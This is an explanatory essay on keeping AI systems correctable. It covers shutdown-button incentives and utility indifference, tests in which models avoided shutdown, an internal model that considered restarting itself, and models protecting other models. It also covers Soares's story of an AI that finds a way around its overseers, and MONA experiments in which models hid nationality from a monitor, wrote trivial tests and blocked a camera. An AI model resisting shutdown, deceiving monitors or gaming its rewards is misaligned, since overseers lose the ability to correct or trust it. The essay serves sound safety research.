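Suppose the programmers write a function that suspends the AI when someone presses a button, without changing the AI's goals. If the AI can edit its own code, it has a reason to delete the function, because being suspended would interfere with those goals. So the programmers add a goal that the button should exist. The AI now protects the button but makes sure that nobody presses it. They then make the AI want the button pressed whenever the operators want it pressed, which gives it a reason to manipulate the operators into never wanting that. If they make it want to shut down after the button is pressed, it may first build a second agent to pursue its original goals.

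Penalties have the same weakness. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that loses points for deceiving its programmers but still gains when they hold false beliefs. Such an agent has a reason to look for ways to influence them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception.

Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. When the programmers forbid one way of reaching a goal, the AI turns to the closest variant they have not forbidden. Each time they block a way of avoiding shutdown, the AI still has its motive for staying on.

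Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that this may be fairly manageable in practice. If developers had really good control over an AI's inhibitions, they could block most routes to a takeover with a few broad ones, such as not lying, not manipulating people, not hacking anything and not doing anything its makers would disapprove of. These would cover most of the tricks above, since influencing the operators would count as manipulation and the makers would be unlikely to approve of the second agent. The programmers would no longer have to foresee every strategy, but the AI's concept of manipulation would have to match theirs even when a narrower one would suit its goals better.

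### Making the AI indifferent

Another approach is to remove the motive to interfere with the button by adjusting how much the AI values shutdown. Suppose the AI assigns a value of 10 to finishing a task and 0 to being shut down first. The operators will press the button with probability 0.4, and interfering with it, whether to prevent or cause shutdown, subtracts 1 from this value. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, while disabling it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the AI disables it.

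The makers could reward shutdown, but too large a reward would give the AI a reason to provoke it. If shutdown earns 20, leaving the button alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, while provoking a press is worth 20 − 1 = 19. That incentive could be more dangerous than the original fault, because an AI that can't reach the button might do something alarming to get the operators to press it. If shutdown earns 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10, while preventing or provoking a press is worth 9.

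With these numbers, any reward between 7.5 and about 11.7 keeps the AI from interfering, which leaves some room for error. But if the AI loses only 0.1 by interfering, the reward has to lie between 9.75 and about 10.2. So if the AI finds ways to lose less by interfering, the reward has to be more exact. The right reward also changes whenever the AI's prospects do. If the AI won a lottery, for example, it would have more to lose from shutdown.

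Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, makes the adjustment automatic. "Utility" here is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. Let *U*_N be the utility function for normal work and *U*_S the one that rewards a proper shutdown. After taking an action *a*, the agent sees whether the operators have pressed the button. Soares and colleagues define its overall utility as

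*U* = *U*_N if they have not pressed it,

*U* = *U*_S + *f*(*a*) if they have,

where *f*(*a*) = E[*U*_N | no press, *a*] − E[*U*_S | press, *a*].

E stands for the value the agent expects, given the condition after the bar. The first term of *f* adds the value the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. In the example, *f* is 10 − 0 = 10. The agent then expects the same value whether or not the operators press the button, so it won't give up any value to change the odds of a press. After a press, it shuts down, because *f* is already fixed and only *U*_S still depends on what it does.

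The gap in the scheme follows from the same property. If interfering with the button doesn't lower the agent's expected utility, then leaving it alone, disabling it and provoking a press are all worth 10, and the agent has no reason to choose the first. It also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the button lowered its expected utility by 0.01, it would expect 9.99, against 10 if it left the command out. Even if *U*_S gives −1,000 for a shutdown in which the machines keep running, the adjustment rises to 1,010, so the total is still 10 and the agent leaves the command out. It would make the same choice when building its own successor.

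The scheme also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss without interfering has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10. Because *f* gives the agent that amount after tails as well, the agent builds the arm. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a repair in which the agent reasons as if something outside the situation had set the button, so it gains nothing by tying the button to the coin. Arbital's contributors suspected that such an agent might come to treat the actual world as nearly impossible.

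Researchers have had more success with simpler agents. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong found that a standard Q-learner, a program that learns by trial and error how good each action is, does not learn to avoid interruptions. It rates a situation by the best action available there, so being forced to stand idle for a few turns doesn't lower the rating. But they assumed an agent that cannot modify itself, so their result doesn't cover the case where utility indifference fails.

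Thornley, Carissa Cullen and others have since trained agents in small grid games to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. In Thorstad's version of one game, a run lasts two steps, and the agent can reach a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button because it then has time to collect both coins on the board. The new kind presses it only about half the time, though it plays well at either length. Thorstad objects that there is no limit to how many coins such an agent could miss, since any number can be placed where the agent can reach them only in a longer run. Some of this loss is unavoidable, however, because an agent that always extended its run when it could gain more would have the motive that the training was meant to remove.

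### Tolerating a button and wanting one

An indifferent AI tolerates its shutdown button. A more ambitious aim is an AI that wants the button to work. If it found the button broken, it would tell the programmers or, if nobody answered, repair it. Yudkowsky often prefers tolerance, because an enthusiastic AI might replace the button with its own idea of what a button should do, or shut itself off "extra hard". An AI that wanted to stay inside a box might build a superintelligence outside the box to keep itself in.

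He also argues that people press a shutdown button when something has gone wrong, and that other things, including the AI's enthusiasm for the button, may have gone wrong earlier without anyone noticing. If the AI only has to leave the button alone, shutdown depends on less of its mind still working properly.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for AIs that rewrite their own code or build other agents. An AI that is merely indifferent to a safety measure made of code will tend to leave it out of the next version. Utility indifference has the same gap, so such an AI needs at least some preference for keeping the measure. Nobody has settled how strong that preference should be. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

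An AI would want the button most fully if it understood why its makers want it. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Generalized principle of cognitive alignment*, suggests asking how we think about a safety problem and whether the AI could think in a corresponding way. We want a button because we may have built the wrong AI. An AI that grasped this would also see that its own idea of "wrong" might be mistaken. If it saw its programmers reach for the button, it would conclude that continuing would probably do harm it couldn't avoid by being clever, and it would want to stop. Yudkowsky values this mainly as a source of ideas. He suspects that such a state of mind would be hard to get right, and that a perfected form of utility indifference might be safer.

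The off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, models part of the idea mathematically. Suppose an AI thinks its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Going ahead without letting the operators intervene has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. If the operators press the switch exactly when the plan is bad, leaving the switch with them has an expected value of 7. The AI therefore has its own reason to keep the switch, but only while the operators know something that it can't find out more easily elsewhere. If it can, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out whether the plan is good and then decide.

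Soares and colleagues add that an AI can be uncertain about the wrong thing. They imagine an AI that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### What current models do

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether AI models would allow themselves to be shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got past the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction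 was worded to take priority over "literally any other". *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal side of interrupting AI, notes that models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to rank higher.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation, which is that the models had conflicting instructions and it was unclear which took priority. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 7 per cent of 1,000 trials. An advance warning that it should allow a shutdown raised this to 84 per cent, and a clear statement that shutdown took priority over the maths raised it to 100 per cent. Compliance stayed at 100 per cent when the researchers told the model that they would wipe and replace it, and also when the shutdown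 came only after it had finished the problems. This test was stricter than Palisade's because it counted any delay as a failure. In a third of the failures without the warning, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

The results are evidence against a strong survival drive, but a commenter on the post pointed out that the coffee argument doesn't depend on one. The models avoided shutdown because it would have kept them from finishing a task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and clear instructions may have outweighed that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that this was a narrow form of the effect, tied to one assignment, and not evidence of a general tendency. Both can be right about the data, but they disagree about whether more capable models, trained on longer tasks, will apply the same reasoning more widely.

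An unclear request might also be fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a way to check a digital signature on the request. They inserted shutdown requests into records of agents at work, using six wordings and ten positions in each of 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs; 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

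Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid unauthorised stop requests in files the models had to read. The Terminal-Bench results show how much the check matters:

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
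| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Gemini stopped for nearly everyone, including impostors, while Fable 5 ignored the impostors but also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. Both behaviors fail Arbital's condition that the button should reflect the operators' decisions. Even an AI disposed to obey its operators can fail this condition if it cannot tell who they are.

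Doubt about who sent the request does not explain every failure. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model said it had put the task first, but in nearly a fifth it agreed to stop but chose the wrong command. The tests also cover only part of Arbital's list. They measure whether a model stops when told to, but provide little evidence about whether it would influence its operators beforehand or build a successor without a button.

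A case at OpenAI comes closer to that. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes an internal model working as a research assistant that learned its instance was about to shut down. The model considered a way of restarting itself, dropped the idea, and warned the researcher about the interruption instead. The OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams did not regard this as misalignment, but said that preparing for shutdown could make other incidents worse. By Yudkowsky's standard, it is worrying that the model looked for a way to restart itself at all, even though it rejected what it found.

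Models may also resist for reasons unrelated to their task. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Removing an AI's stake in its own survival would not remove either motive.

### What developers ask of their models

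Anthropic describes how it wants its model to behave in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). It asks Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, even over its other ethical values. Claude may object openly or decline to take part, but it should not resist correction through deceit or sabotage. Anthropic wants Claude to tolerate correction whether or not it agrees, but also explains its reasons and hopes Claude will endorse them. The main reason is that training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values without the model knowing it, which is very close to what Yudkowsky wanted an AI to think about its shutdown button.

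The combination makes sense given his worry about enthusiasm. If flawed training has damaged the values that would lead Claude to endorse oversight, a separate habit of not resisting may still hold.

OpenAI added a principle to its Model Spec in October 2026 on cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). To cooperate, a model must at least tolerate a shutdown button, but it doesn't have to care about the button for its own sake. OpenAI had also explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that models should follow a chain of command and not pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. That removes one motive for resisting shutdown, since an AI with its own project of helping humanity could not carry it out while switched off.

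The Spec's newer emphasis on judgment introduces endorsement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to understand human values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec and is looking for training methods that would help them absorb its principles.

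## Limiting: can an AI be kept from thinking about a domain?

Makers who have not finished directing an AI can still limit it. Yudkowsky calls confining an AI to approved kinds of plan "conservative planning". The AI generalizes from those plans as narrowly as it can.

Suppose an AI orders supplies for a laboratory, and a software update gives it access to the laboratory's bank account. If its programmers had blacklisted unlicensed dealers, it could still take out a loan, because they never thought to forbid that. If they had whitelisted orders from three known suppliers, it would not use the account. The whitelist makes the AI safer but also less useful, because it would have to ask before switching to a cheaper supplier.

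An AI that pauses itself when it gains an unvetted ability follows the same rule. Yudkowsky prefers this to relying on programmers with a pause button because a gain could come faster than they can react, even if no earlier gain has. The AI only has to notice that something odd has happened and suspend itself, which it may be able to do even if it has no idea how to use the new ability safely.

### Unwanted searches inside wanted ones

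The coffee-fetching AI's search for ways to stay switched on would arise from a search that people wanted it to do. To keep an AI from thinking about a domain, its makers therefore have to control which computations start which others. Arbital calls the question of how to do this a major open problem.

It is also hard to keep a domain out of the AI's model of the world. The shutdown button affects things the AI observes, so the best explanation of those observations includes the button. An AI that has never heard of the button might still notice that its work stops for several hours after certain kinds of error. It could then plan around the stoppages, using something in its model that serves as a representation of the button. Arbital's alternative is to let the AI represent the button but keep that part of the model from influencing its plans. That would be difficult to check, because an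 AI that avoids the errors to prevent stoppages looks like one that is working carefully.

Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) gives the fullest account of the problem. It responds to people who hope to train an AI not to deceive anyone. In the story it tells, an AI designing a new kind of bacterium sends batches of experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its training has given it mechanisms that shut down any thought leading towards deception, including thoughts about the operators reviewing its instructions. The AI notices that longer batches bring longer delays. The operators are causing the delays by checking the batches, but the AI can't think about that. It estimates a chance of more than 1 per cent that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

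The AI treats this as a scheduling problem and finds that the delays depend on the length and novelty of a batch, and on the kind of questions the operators have been asking that day. Its next thoughts come too close to deception, and its training blocks them. The part of the AI that handles stalled work then restates the problem, as it would for any stalled task, this time as an abstract network in which points stand for the operators and numbers show how carefully each tends to check. The AI has used such networks for strategy games and for routing computer traffic, and its mechanisms against deception have never had to work on them. It searches the network and finds a plan to send a dozen small requests first and the large batch on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way around its operators without having any of the thoughts that its training blocks.

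Soares admits that the details are implausible, but argues that every step is a useful habit and that developers can't train an AI out of looking at problems from another angle without crippling it. Deceiving the operators would help this AI reach its goal, and a good general reasoner can discover a useful fact like that in many ways. He adds that an AI that seems honest early in its development provides little reassurance, because it has not yet learned the more abstract ways of discovering such facts.

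Soares sees at least two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception would never advance, so that it could freely consider deceiving its operators and would always decide against it. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is directing. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its habits of thought in the harmful way, which is limiting. Soares does not think limiting is impossible, but he thinks it requires a much deeper understanding of the AI's workings than supporters of limiting expect.

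A commenter on the post objected that this AI was bound to fail because it had a real desire to build the bacterium but only a set of flinches against deception. If it had an equally strong desire to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would search its own plans for anything misleading and be pleased to find it. Two desires can coexist stably. For example, an agent that maximises log *A* + log *B*, where *A* and *B* measure its success at two goals, will not abandon either, because its score falls without limit as *A* or *B* approaches zero.

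Another commenter doubted that training would produce the second desire. Building a bacterium is a concrete goal, while avoiding deception means avoiding a huge and poorly defined range of behaviour. Penalties might produce only more flinches, which the AI would treat as obstacles once it noticed them. The first commenter conceded that punishing deception also punishes getting caught. The first commenter's objection shows that Soares's outcome is not inevitable, but it does so by switching from limiting to directing, because an AI that checks its plans for deception has to think about deception.

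Carlsmith is more hopeful about limiting. He points out that an AI can seize power deliberately only if its search for plans includes plans for doing so. He suggests that if developers could edit or filter the plans an AI considers, they might remove the dangerous ones before the AI evaluates them, including those it would have liked. It could also help if the AI had been rewarded for considering some kinds of plan and not others. But in Soares's story, the plan of making a dozen small requests and then waiting until a certain weekday looks harmless, so a filter would have to detect why the AI had chosen it.

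The AI in the story has what amounts to a blacklist of thoughts, and a whitelist might do better. If its developers had approved abstract networks only for games and routing, the AI would have had to stop before drawing a network of its operators. But the developers would then have to approve combinations of methods and subjects. With 50 methods and 40 subjects there are 2,000 combinations, and much of an AI's value in research would come from trying combinations that nobody had thought of.

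### Will not and cannot

Developers can already keep a model out of a domain more crudely, by never teaching it the subject. Arbital does not distinguish an AI that *will not* act in a domain from one that *cannot* because it lacks the knowledge, and the two may behave identically for years. The omnipotence test distinguishes them because it assumes the AI knows every fact. An AI that was waiting for approval would still wait, but the behaviour of one that had merely been ignorant would now depend on goals that nobody had aligned in that domain. Ignorance acts as a barrier here, like a missing network cable, so keeping an AI ignorant is closer to opposing than to limiting, even if the AI never looks for a way around it.

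In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such ignorance holds up. They were worried about people who download a model and retrain it for harmful purposes, not about a model with plans of its own. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) from scratch, and tested them with harmless questions as a stand-in for questions about biological weapons. A filter flagged every training document containing at least two terms from a list. The strict version removed all of these, about 8 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, so this version removed only 5 per cent of that phase's documents.

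The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no overall loss of general knowledge or common sense, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing material. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after training.

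The ignorance was much less effective when someone supplied the material with the question. In a test of 1,000 questions based on biology papers, the filtered models answered well if they could read the abstract containing the answer. One would expect this from models that lacked the information rather than refused to use it. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped models from using the abstract this way. But none of the defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

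O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running a model on its own computers could connect it to a database of the missing material only for trusted users. The company would then open a domain on request, as with a whitelist, although the restraint would lie in the database rather than in the model.

They also suspect that filtering can remove knowledge but not tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, but a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. If this suspicion is right, filtering can make an AI unable to do something but is a poor way to make it unwilling to do it.

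In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered it out of the training data, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Token filtering also slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, but not of subjects less closely related to medicine.

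Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. They think it was learning to separate familiar from unfamiliar material, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants from a limited AI. It could recognise that a question belonged to the closed domain without knowing the domain's contents. It was less good at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers could not easily have opened one and kept the other closed.

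Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much it costs to undo filtering. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Filtering barely changed the models' predictions of non-viral sequences, and it did more damage to viral predictions in larger models. But retraining on the missing data restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. Such a dataset could be expensive to create, since O'Brien and colleagues report that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000. For proteins, though, most of the relevant data is already public.

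When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model further on measurements of non-viral proteins, it recovered 63 per cent of the performance it had lost in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, without seeing any of the forbidden data. An unfiltered model given the same extra training still performed much better. Even so, a model can infer things about a removed subject from related ones, and a more capable model may infer more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that filtering the enormous datasets behind general-purpose models is expensive and error-prone, and can lower the quality of the data.

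### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit an AI by changing what its training rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat what led to a high total. Ordinary training at step *t* maximises

*r*_t + *r*_(t+1) + … + *r*_T,

the sum of all rewards from now until the last step *T*. An agent can therefore learn to do something now that makes later rewards easier to collect, such as tampering with a sensor. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximises only

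*r*_t + *a*_t,

where *a*_t is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

In MONA, the closed domain is the agent's influence over its own future rewards. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent may "know" how to cheat undetectably but does not "care" about what it would gain later. MONA therefore removes the agent's motive to cheat for later gain, but not necessarily its ability to do so.

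In one experiment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It credited a Welsh teacher with a very low debt-to-income ratio, and described an otherwise identical English teacher as having very little disposable income. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

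In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor code passed. Training with MONA gave a lower measured score, but the code did better on separate tests. In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole watched by a camera. Ordinary training, but not MONA, taught it to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice.

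The agent loses any good strategy that its overseer would not have understood in advance. For example, move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found it. They measured the trade-off in the grid world. When the overseer's judgement was poor, the agent had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well, but if it looked too far ahead, it began to cheat. An intermediate distance worked even with a very unreliable overseer.

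The overseer also has to judge plans by how good they seem beforehand. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model later made, the hidden nationality signals returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid-world result and adds several kinds of learned approval, as a first step towards finding how much approval can depend on results before the protection disappears.

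MONA passes only half of the omnipotence test. Learning every fact would not give the agent a reason to arrange its later rewards. But in the test the AI can also bring about any outcome in a single move, and MONA does not protect against cheating within one step. It leaves the agent with a motive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. Each step must therefore be too small to do unacceptable harm, which Farquhar and colleagues think could severely restrict a very capable AI. MONA also does not remove a habit of long-term scheming that a model has picked up elsewhere in its training.

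In early 2025 they advised against using MONA yet, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating. That advice looks weaker now. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents often cheat and sometimes reason explicitly about fooling whoever grades them. But one of the most common tricks is writing the expected test answers into the code instead of solving the problem. An agent can do that in a single step, so MONA would not prevent it unless developers divided the work into smaller steps or found another way to catch it.
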